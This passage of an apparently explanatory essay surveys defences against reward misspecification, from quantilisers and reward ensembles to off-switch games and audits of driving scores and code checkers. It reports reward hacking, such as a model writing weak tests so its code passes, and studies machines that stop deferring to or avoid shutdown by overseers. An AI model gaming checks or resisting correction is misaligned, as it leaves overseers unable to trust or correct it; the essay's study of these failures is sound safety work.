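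The bound covers a single choice. If each of 100 independent choices has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Choosing each step of a plan separately is worse still. A taxi that uses q = 0.5 for each of 20 manoeuvres in a row can make a particular sequence 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it would be with human drivers. Drawing whole plans avoids this compounding, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

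The proof also assumes that unscored effects can only be harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee fails if they can also bring unlimited benefits. Suppose the unscored effects of human driving average zero, because some drivers let children cross and others frighten them. The top 1% of drivers by score may all be ones who frighten children, and the zero average puts no limit on the harm they do.

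Two small tests suggest how quantilisers work in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent moves around a grid with up to four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and a faulty tile that displays a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An ordinary learner spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilising agent collected a similar displayed reward and a much higher true one, though its results varied more. This is because an agent that picks at random among four good tiles and one faulty tile, and stays on the tile it picks, earns a true reward of 0.72 on average.

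Carey used recordings of people playing three simple video games and gave each program a misleading reward. In one game, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned its reward for leaning forwards. Programs trained to maximise these rewards did badly at all three games, and quantilisers beat them every time. But only one quantiliser, with q = 0.01 in the hopping game, clearly beat imitation of the human players. In the other two games, including the only one where the guarantee applied, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

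The soft best-of-N that Khattar and colleagues tried on a robot arm also picks candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues published a related method for language models that keeps the selected answers close to the model's usual ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) say in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this method's results don't get worse as the number of candidates grows, but that it rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

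### Lowering uncertain scores

These methods treat all unusual candidates alike, but a designer may have some idea which scores are unreliable. *Pessimism* means subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each score. A designer can estimate that uncertainty by training several reward models, known as an *ensemble*, and measuring how much they disagree.

| Answer | Scores from three models | Average | Standard deviation | Average − 0.5 × standard deviation |
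|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B | 10, 9, 2 | 7 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

B has the higher average, but pessimism favours A, because one of the models may have detected a fault in B that the others missed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking. But like a panel of AI judges, an ensemble can't catch errors that all its members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports such shared errors and concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

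Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty from unfamiliarity instead. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the numbers that a reward model computes internally for each answer. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike its training answers, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward model's score. They trained the network on a language model's own answers to school maths problems (GSM8K), then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets of problems. The table gives the share of correct answers when the program selects from 512 candidates, with the best result for any number of candidates in brackets.

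| How the program selects | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty only | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty worked better than early stopping, which reached only 79.3% even at the best possible stopping point. But the penalty without the reward model did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the harder problems, so most of the benefit came from choosing familiar answers. Familiarity may partly reflect format, because the researchers' example of a hacked answer was long, wrong and not in the required format. On a task where the best answers are unusual, the same penalty could remove them.

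Pessimism may also cause problems later in training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that models kept closer to their original behaviour in early training show more reward hacking afterwards. They trained a language model with a penalty for departing from that behaviour, set at three different strengths, then trained each version further against an ensemble. As the penalty increased, their measure of accumulated damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then to 145.8.

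This is weak evidence, since three results fall in a given order by chance one time in six. The later training also used a stronger penalty for the more conservative models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the early training. And for most of that training the gap between score and true performance was negative, which by the paper's definition means that the score had grown less than true performance, relative to their starting points.

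### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot should treat this reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, and stay uncertain about what the designer wants in others.

In one example, a robot has to reach a target. The designer wrote a reward that covers dirt paths and grass but never considered lava, which the robot later encounters. If the robot follows the reward literally, it treats crossing lava as having no penalty.

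Inverse reward design works backwards from the written reward to the true ones that might lie behind it. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward, setting) ∝ e^(βR)

where R is the true reward earned by a robot that follows the written reward in the designer's setting, and β measures how skilled the designer is. A possible true reward becomes more likely if the written one would have served it well.

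Suppose the robot starts with a 90% probability that lava is harmless and a 10% probability that crossing it carries a 100-point penalty. The designer's maps contained no lava, so the written reward works equally well in both cases and the probabilities stay the same. Crossing saves 4 points of travel but loses 10 on average, so the robot goes round. If the possible penalty were only 20 points, the average loss would be 2 and the robot would cross. A more cautious robot that plans for the worst plausible case would still go round.

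Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, give a driving example. Engineers who design a reward in clear weather may forget that a car should slow down on a wet road. A car that recognised rain as new could drive cautiously, but it would need sensors and software that distinguish wet roads from dry ones. Planning for the worst case may also make the car avoid harmless new things, such as fresh paint.

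Ratner and her colleagues used the same idea to make rewards easier to write. With the usual trial and error, fixing the behaviour in one test environment often spoils it in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program looks for a common reward under which all the resulting behaviours are good.

For example, a designer might set the penalty for crossing grass at 2 and gravel at 1 on one map, then gravel at 5 and mud at 1 on another. The two figures for gravel conflict, but the robot should still prefer gravel to grass and mud to gravel, and many reward functions would each fit both preferences.

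The researchers tested this with 30 people who set rewards for five grid maps and 60 who set them for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible true reward in new environments, by 69.8%. In further tests with easier and harder sets of maps, the reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret.

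The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With only two types, the task was easy with or without the method, and with all five, the designer again had to balance them all at once. The participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take, so the study tested how well people turn a known goal into numbers, but not how well they decide what they want.

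### Asking before acting

A robot that is unsure what people want can also ask them. Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues formalised this in 2016 as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot try to maximise the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward from what the person says and does.

Their paper *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a simple case to work out when such a machine would let itself be switched off. The machine can carry out a plan of unknown value U, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let a person decide. If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, the plan goes ahead only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of acting or switching off at once.

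Suppose a taxi proposes a route that is either good (+10) or bad (−10), and a human dispatcher can veto it.

| Chance the route is good | Act at once | Ask a dispatcher who is always right | Ask a dispatcher who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 7.99 |

At 60%, asking even a fallible dispatcher is worthwhile. At 90%, the taxi does better by ignoring a fallible dispatcher. At 99.9%, asking a perfect dispatcher gains only 0.01, which even a brief delay could outweigh.

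The machine therefore stops deferring once it becomes confident, even if it is wrong. Suppose the taxi's model of what people want includes time, cost and comfort but not the safety of children on the pavement. Under this model, every veto of the short cut past the school looks like a mistake by the dispatcher. After enough vetoes, the taxi might conclude that the dispatcher is unreliable and stop asking. Ryan Carey, who also ran the quantiliser tests, constructed cases like this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), where errors in the machine's model remove its reason to obey a shutdown command.

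Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine with an accurate model should sometimes overrule people, as when a toddler tells a driverless car to stop on a motorway. To guard against a false model, Russell proposes starting with beliefs broad enough never to rule out the true goal. This is hard, because a designer who forgot the children would have to leave room for them without knowing what was missing. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) suggests that robots should look for signs that their model is wrong and lean towards obedience. For example, a taxi could treat repeated vetoes at the same place as a sign that its model leaves something out.

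*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine that shares its goal with a perfectly rational person may still do best to avoid shutdown if each can see things the other can't. If the taxi's sensors show a hazard ahead that the dispatcher's screen doesn't, the dispatcher may veto a necessary detour.

Assistance games are also hard to solve, and for years researchers solved only very small ones. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs they wanted. People needed fewer actions to finish their houses with its help. This shows that the approach can scale to a large problem, but the assistant learned from a model of human players, and mistakes in Minecraft do little harm.

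### Not aiming at the grade

All these methods, however cautious, still choose plans by a score. The AI researcher Alex Turner objects to this in his post *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022). He argues that a system that seeks high evaluations can exploit any mistake the evaluator makes. A more capable system will find more of these mistakes, and nobody is likely to build an evaluator that withstands every plan such a system could generate.

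A companion post compares two children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other cares about working hard. The first child gets what he wants if he fools his mother, while the second has no reason to try. Turner would therefore train AI systems to care about the result itself, using rewards to shape their values without making high reward their goal. He thinks these values don't have to be perfect, because the system isn't searching for plans that exploit their flaws.

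Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that instilling the right values is much the same problem as evaluating plans correctly. Flawed rewards could produce a child who cares about looking busy. Shah also pointed out that a designer who uses an evaluator doesn't have to specify in advance which values the system should have.

*Reward Function Design*, a later post, gives some support to both sides. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would be very rewarding. Their learned values outweigh the reward, much as Turner hopes an AI system's would. But a system that plans ahead also uses its learned values to judge plans it has never tried, and it may judge them wrongly. Feedback after the system acts can correct its values, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory.

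The post also describes a dilemma about how long to train. Further training fits a system's motivations more closely to the reward, including the reward's mistakes. Stopping all such learning after a set time would prevent this, but the post treats this as too crude. It suggests limiting only certain kinds of update, though it offers no complete solution.

Nobody has shown how to instil chosen values reliably, and Turner's alternative doesn't apply to a route planner or best-of-N, which have no values apart from the score. *MONA* (2025), by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead keeps the evaluator but limits what a system can gain by misleading it. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write weak tests that its code could easily pass. MONA rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement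 of that step and ignores later results, so the model gained nothing by weakening its tests. The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and it may miss good strategies whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

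## Checking an evaluation function before and during use

A cautious search does less damage with a faulty score, but someone still has to find the faults. This table starts with the checks that take the least work. The first two need only arithmetic, so a designer can do them before training anything.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Score pairs of outcomes whose order is obvious | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
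| Work out the trade-off rates | A trip is worth taking even if the car crashes every few kilometres |
| Change one objective and hold the rest fixed | Driving on the wrong side of the road leaves the score unchanged |
| Search hard against the score in a simulator and look at the winners | The best-scoring plans swerve or break traffic rules |
| Track some measures that the score leaves out | The score rises while lane keeping gets worse |
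| Repeat the checks after every round of training and every change to the system | An improvement disappears when the car gets a new controller |

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) exam
ines the rewards in 19 papers about programs that learn to drive. It studies ten of them in detail, usually through correspondence with the designers. One test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher score, though hardly anyone would choose it.

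A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose the taxi earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 4 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 5 − 4 = 1 point, which is more than the 0 points for staying parked.

Raising the penalty to 20 points puts the two outcomes in the right order, with −15 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. To see whether 20 is enough, we can ask how often the taxi could crash before staying parked scored better. If it completes a share p of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest, its average score is 10p − 15(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.6. That means three completed trips for every two crashes, or two crashes in 40 km of driving. Under this reward, driving scores better than staying parked for any taxi that crashes less than once every 20 km.

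Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the same nine rewards and compared the results with American crash statistics. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score higher on average by driving than by staying parked. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, because it multiplies the rate for their age group by 37. One of the rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

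The same calculation can be reversed to set the penalty from an acceptable crash rate. If the company accepts at most one crash per million kilometres, and a kilometre earns 1 point, the penalty has to be at least a million points. A penalty this large can stop a program from learning to drive, because while it still crashes constantly, it scores best by not moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that rises to its full size during training.

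### Eight checks on published rewards

These two comparisons are the second and third of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. They treat failing any of the first four as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last four as a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the published work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Points for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in the middle of the lane | Found in 13 of 19 papers |
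| 2. Wrong order | A clearly worse outcome with a higher score | 7 of 9 rewards |
| 3. Wrong attitude to risk | Driving scores better than parking at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No disasters, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track when a better line was available |
| 5. Missing objectives | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | No count |
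| 6. Double counting | Two measures of the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Weights that the designer adjusted until the program behaved well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details, such as when a run ends | 9 of 10 papers |

One of the shaping rewards was a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues examined in detail separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or gave any guarantee that they were safe.

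*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people checking by hand cannot verify that a reward for something as complex as driving never encourages bad behaviour by mistake. It proposes automating the checks, starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. This is a fair criticism of the search for loopholes, but comparing a crash with a parked car takes a few minutes and would have exposed flaws in seven of the nine rewards.

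### Changing one thing at a time

A score can pass both comparisons and still miss something important. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for such gaps in PDMS, the driving score that combines two safety gates with progress, near misses and comfort. They took plans that followed the correct route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing the speed. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted plans in which both plans avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made almost equal progress and had identical scores for near misses and comfort.

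The shifted plans travelled an average of 8.80 metres against the direction of the lane. Their mean PDMS differed from that of the correct plans by 0.000019, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulator measures driving direction, but PDMS gives it a weight of zero.

A score can also include a measure but barely change with it. Only 0.14% of the results that Zhu and colleagues collected failed the pass-or-fail comfort test in PDMS, so a ride can get much rougher before it loses any points. DiffusionDrive v2, one of the planners they tested, had 800 candidate plans for each scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, about 147 on average. Peak sideways acceleration in the tied plans ranged from about 1 to 6 metres per second squared.

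The simulator can also hide differences between plans. Its controller steers a simulated car along the plan, and PDMS scores the car's movement, which is usually smoother than the plan. When the researchers smoothed the positions in DiffusionDrive v2's plans, they removed at least 70% of the wobble, but the average PDMS changed by less than 0.01. In plans from Qwen-Drive, another planner, acceleration peaked at 1.65 metres per second squared on average, while the simulated car reached only 0.28. This may do no harm if the real car has a similar controller, but the designer cannot tell from PDMS how the same plan would work with a different one.

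### Searching hard and looking at the winners

The next check is to run a much stronger search in simulation than the system will use in practice, and inspect the highest-scoring plans. Zhu and colleagues did this with TOAD, a method that improves the plans an existing driving program proposes. Each round samples 64 plans, keeps the eight with the highest predicted PDMS and samples new ones near them.

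After one round, the top plan's official PDMS had risen by 0.008, but its score for driving in the right direction had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. Further rounds changed little. TOAD normally applies a rule that also penalises discomfort and departures from the original proposal, rather than using the top plan. After ten rounds, this rule gave a direction score of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the top plan. In a version of TOAD whose target includes direction, search slightly improved the direction score. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the new target may not be the only reason.

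Average scores don't show what the winning plans look like. In one scene chosen as an illustration, a visibly wobbling plan scored 0.979, while the path a human driver took scored 0.878. Anyone who looked at the two paths on a map would notice the problem.

### Scores above human driving

*DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues) describes a system that ranks thousands of candidate plans and follows the one it rates highest. The paper also calculates how well the system would do if it always chose the plan with the highest official PDMS among its top candidates. The scores below are out of 100.

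| Choice | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| System's own first choice | 86.5 | 91.9 |
| Best of its top 4 | 89.6 | 94.5 |
| Best of its top 16 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Best of its top 256 | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| Human driver | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The best of 256 candidates scores 3.9 points more than the human drivers. Its progress score is 9.6 points higher, and progress makes up 5/12 of the total score, so this difference adds 4.0 points and accounts for the whole lead. Both score at least 99.9 on every other measure.

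The winning plans therefore went further in four seconds than the human drivers did. Progress was measured against a reference planner that, according to *MomADv2* (2026), has privileged information about the scene. Some of the human drivers may have been needlessly slow, and others may have held back because a child stood near the kerb or another driver seemed unsure, but PDMS counts both as lost progress.

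The best of 256 is also chosen with hindsight that no real car could have, because the official scorer uses what the other road users did next. *S2Planner* (2026) adds that the software plans only once per scene, so PDMS doesn't measure how well a system drives over longer periods among people who respond to it.

Systems without hindsight have begun to reach the human score. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, DrivoR, driving software from Kirby and colleagues, scored 94.8 on PDMS, the same as the human drivers. Whether the equal score means it drives as well as they do depends on what PDMS leaves out.

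Under EPDMS, the extended score, if the human driver scored zero on some term in a scene, every plan gets full marks for that term, according to *PlanWAM* (2026). This avoids penalising a plan for crossing a white line to pass a broken-down lorry, as the human did, but a plan that crosses the line for no reason in the same scene also gets full marks for that term. Human drivers still score only 90.3 out of 100 on EPDMS, according to *SimWAM* (2026). A company whose system beats that figure could look at the scenes where the system outscores the human driver by the most and ask why the driver held back. It could also use a test based on human judgement, such as one *SimWAM* describes, which compares each plan with three that people have rated from 0 to 10.

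### Measures that stay out of the score

Zhu and colleagues also compared planners before and after optimisation. The earlier versions had mostly learned by imitating human drivers, and the later ones had further training by reinforcement learning, with PDMS or a similar metric as the reward. *Heading jitter* adds up the changes in how sharply the planned path turns, so it is high when the path wobbles.

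| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Correct direction | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 to 0.905 | 0.860 to 0.802 | 0.980 to 0.967 | 0.50 to 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 to 0.903 | 0.857 to 0.832 | 0.980 to 0.974 | 0.64 to 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive, v1 to v2 | 0.881 to 0.909 | 0.860 to 0.840 | 0.981 to 0.968 | 0.62 to 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 to 0.905 | 0.863 to 0.851 | 0.987 to 0.985 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
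| NoRD | 0.738 to 0.846 | 0.813 to 0.827 | 0.946 to 0.963 | 0.99 to 0.78 |

PDMS rose for all five planners. Four of them got worse at lane keeping and their plans wobbled more, though Qwen-Drive's changes were small and the fall in its direction score could be chance. NoRD improved on PDMS and most of the other measures, so raising PDMS doesn't have to make the others worse. It started with a lower PDMS, which left more room for improvement. It also chooses only from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from producing strange plans, but the researchers didn't test this.

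NoRD's results also show why a company should look at the parts of a score separately. Its progress measure rose by 0.091, although its plans became slower and shorter. PDMS counts progress as zero whenever a plan fails a safety gate, so the measure rose mainly because the share of plans that passed increased from 81.7% to 92.3%. Progress among the plans that passed hardly changed.

Adding the missing measures to the score doesn't guarantee that they will improve. ReCogDrive-2B's EPDMS, which includes lane keeping, rose from 0.834 to 0.854 even though its lane keeping fell, because gains on other measures outweighed the loss. Once the company trains on a measure, it also needs a different one for comparison.

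Two measures together can be more informative than either alone. California requires companies to report how often a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, as well as every collision. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver who takes over early makes the car look worse on takeovers and better on collisions.

### Repeating the checks when the system changes

So far, each simulated car has followed a single plan. Zhu and colleagues also had the planners replan every half second for four seconds, in 288 scenes chosen because an earlier planner had failed on them or on similar ones. In one version, a controller steered the car along each plan, as in the usual PDMS test. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly along each plan. The table shows how much optimisation changed each planner's PDMS.

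| Planner | Change with the controller | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD (search, not training) | +0.073 | +0.093 |

The same training made three planners much better when tested with the controller but much worse without it. For example, training reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased it from 26 to 111 with playback.

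Repeated planning seems to be part of the reason. When the simulator carried out only Qwen-Drive's first plan, switching from the controller to playback changed the trained version's score by 0.005. In an earlier set of 287 playback scenes, 83% of its plans slowed the car between half a second and one second ahead. But the car followed each plan for only half a second before a new one replaced it, usually with a higher speed. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second and left the road.

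The results don't show that these planners would crash on a real road, because no real car follows its plans exactly and the other road users in these scenes didn't react. But a company that replaces its controller can't assume that the benefits of earlier training will remain.

### Auditing a checker as the model improves

A program that checks a model's outputs also needs regular audits, but these can become misleading as the model improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied checkers that each cover one part of a task. Suppose a taxi's plan succeeds only if it is both legal and comfortable, and one checker scores legality. The company audits this checker by comparing its scores for successful and failed plans. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half.

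A perfect legality checker gives every legal plan the same score, so it can't separate successful plans from failed plans that are legal. If 40 of 100 failed plans are legal but uncomfortable, its AUC for telling success from failure is 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80. If the taxi hardly ever breaks the law after training, and 96 of 100 failed plans are legal, the AUC falls to 0.04 + 0.96/2 = 0.52, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, although the checker is still perfect. In a test with maths problems, the AUC of a perfect answer-format checker fell from 0.922 to 0.519 as the model's success rate rose from 30% to 65%.

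A company that sees this drop might retrain the checker on the model's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this on a benchmark where AI models design programs that analyse heart recordings within limits on time and memory. They had four checkers that perfectly spotted designs over the limits, with an AUC of 1.

| How they retrained the checkers | AUC for spotting designs over the limits |
|---|---|
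| Labels for overall success | 0.52 to 0.91 |
| Labels for meeting the limits | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Labels for meeting the limits, with earlier outputs added | 1.00 for all four |

In one case, retraining made the checker worse even though the labels were correct, because the improved model produced too few designs over the limits for the checker to learn from. A company should therefore keep old failures for testing and retraining, and test each checker on the fault it is meant to detect. The retraining experiment used small checkers and one benchmark, so the effect on the large language models that grade chatbots is unknown.

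Audits also have to catch cheating that the ordinary checker misses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the training records can't reveal this cheating, because the same records could result from different numbers of correct answers. Auditors therefore have to put at least some of the answers through a more reliable check.

Better checks take more resources, and *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers how to allocate a limited number of them. In a common training method, a model writes several answers to a problem and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. Suppose one of eight answers passes a weak test by cheating and gets 1 point, while the rest get 0. The average is 1/8, so the cheating answer scores 7/8 above it, and training strongly encourages similar answers. If seven of the eight pass, each passing answer is only 1/8 above the average. This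 suggests checking groups with few passes first.

Changing the reward for a caught cheat from 1 to 0 gives all eight answers the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Changing it to −1 instead discourages the cheat as strongly as the original reward encouraged it. In tests on LeetCode programming problems, combining the −1 reward with checking the groups with few passes first suppressed cheating with half the number of strong checks. With a reward of 0, that order was no better than checking groups at random.

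Designers can also audit a checker before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues trained models against seven kinds of flawed checker. Using an audit and a short trial run, they could predict whether a model would learn to pad its explanations or stop learning. The audit covered how often the checker picked the wrong explanation and whether it scored explanations too high or too low, and the trial run showed how often it gave full marks.

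### When a check fails

If the score leaves out something that matters, the company can add a measure for it. When Zhu and colleagues recalculated PDMS with driving direction as an extra term of weight 5, the wrong-way plans in the 42 pairs scored on average 0.278 less than the correct ones. But the weights then add up to 17, so a plan that drives the wrong way and does everything else perfectly still scores 12/17, or 0.71. If no amount of progress should make up for driving the wrong way, direction has to be a limit. Using direction as a gate increased the average difference to 0.797.

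A pass-fail measure that nearly everything passes needs a stricter threshold or a continuous scale. Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous versions of the comfort term. The strictest reduced DiffusionDrive v2's lead over v1 by about a third on the difficult scenes, but v2 stayed ahead with all three. The new terms still measured the simulated car's movement after the controller had smoothed it, so to penalise a wobbling plan, the company would have to score the plan itself.

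If the score can't be repaired well, because nobody can measure what is going wrong or the measures outside the score keep getting worse, the company should stop optimising and go back to the last version that passed the checks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It can still use the score to remove clearly bad plans and let people choose among the rest. If it repairs the score, it has to repeat the checks, starting with the crash and the parked car, because a new term changes the trade-off rates and introduces new errors for search to find.
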